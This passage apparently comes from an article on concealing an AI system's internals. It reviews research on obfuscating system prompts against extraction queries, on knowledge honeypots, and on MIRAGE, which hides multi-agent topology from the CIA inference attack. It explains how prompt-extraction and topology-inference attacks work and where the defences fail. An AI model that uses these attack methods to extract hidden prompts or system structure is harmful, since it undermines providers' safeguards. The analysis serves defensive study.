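When the model does need instructions, a provider can try to give them in a form that nobody can read. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, use the fact that a model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. They replace the system prompt with lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words but have the same effect. If $s$ is the original prompt, they look for the substitute $s'$ that minimises

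$$\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(s, s', u),$$

where $\ell$ measures how much the model's outputs differ under the two prompts when a user sends request $u$. The search starts from random values and adjusts them using 640 sample requests. Pape and colleagues also tried a version made of real tokens, but it gave too much away. The substitute for an instruction to use a pirate accent still contained the word "pirate".

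The numerical version preserved the prompts' effects. On one set of questions, answers under the original and obfuscated prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.80 between separate runs of the original prompt and 0.73 when there was no prompt. Pape and colleagues then tried 105 queries designed to extract the prompt. On average, between 2.5 and 18 of these revealed an ordinary prompt in full, depending on the style the prompt specified, but none revealed an obfuscated prompt.

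An attacker with the model's weights and the obfuscated numbers could recover fragments such as "pirate accent", but not a coherent set of instructions. Pape and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic, since an outsider would rarely have both.

Obfuscation doesn't prevent inference from ordinary answers, because it is designed to keep those answers the same. A model with an obfuscated prompt to talk like a pirate still talks like one, and a customer needs only one reply to notice. An obfuscated triage prompt would leave the verdicts unchanged, so a customer could test them as before.

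The method requires the provider to feed numbers directly into the model, which is feasible with an open model on its own servers but not through an ordinary text interface. Most of the test prompts were very short, and the longest, a leaked prompt for a GPT Store character, had about 70 words. Coding agents' prompts run to thousands of words, and the search could lose any rule that the sample requests didn't trigger.

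### Decoys

A provider can also mislead an outsider by adding false information. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a "knowledge honeypot" against people who try to copy a model by questioning it. Earlier honeypots help the owner identify a copy afterwards, while this one is meant to steer the copier towards decoys during the attempt. This would be risky for a security vendor, because an honest customer mistaken for a copier would receive false verdicts and might ignore a real attack.

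Decoys are safer when they concern something customers don't need to know, such as how a team of agents divides its work. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, September 2026) presents MIRAGE, which hides the real connections between agents behind false ones. MIRAGE defends against CIA, an attack that uses specially designed requests to make a system include its agents' intermediate outputs in the final answer. CIA then infers which agents are connected from how much one output seems to depend on another.

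MIRAGE keeps the same agents but designs a false layout, in which every agent still contributes to the final answer. If $E$ is the set of real connections and $E'$ the set of false ones, it measures the difference between the layouts as

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}.$$

For example, if each layout has three connections and they share one, there are five different connections in total and $\rho$ is 0.8. MIRAGE then edits the text that an outsider might see. It adds material that makes unconnected agents seem to rely on each other, and rewords outputs to hide real connections. The agents still exchange the original text through the real layout.

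He and colleagues tested MIRAGE on systems built with three design methods, using 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. The table compares MIRAGE with two simpler defences for one of these methods. The score is the chance that CIA ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Defence | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Maths (SVAMP) | Programming (HumanEval) |
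|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction against disclosure attempts | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Markers that separate user text from instructions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| MIRAGE | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

MIRAGE protected the layout better than the other defences, with little effect on how well the agents did their tasks. But CIA still did better than guessing. Making the false layout differ more from the real one improved the protection but reduced accuracy somewhat.

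The main experiments used only CIA and did not include an attacker who knew about the decoy, which is a serious gap for a defence that works by deception. He and colleagues count how many plausible layouts differ enough from the real one to serve as decoys, reasoning that more alternatives make the real layout harder to pick out. This count is a good measure of protection against an informed attacker only if all the layouts seem equally likely. The scores above 0.5 suggest that the real one still looks more likely from the edited text.

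Many services could avoid the problem without a decoy. CIA needs the agents' intermediate outputs, and a triage service that returns only a verdict from a fixed list can't include them in its answer.
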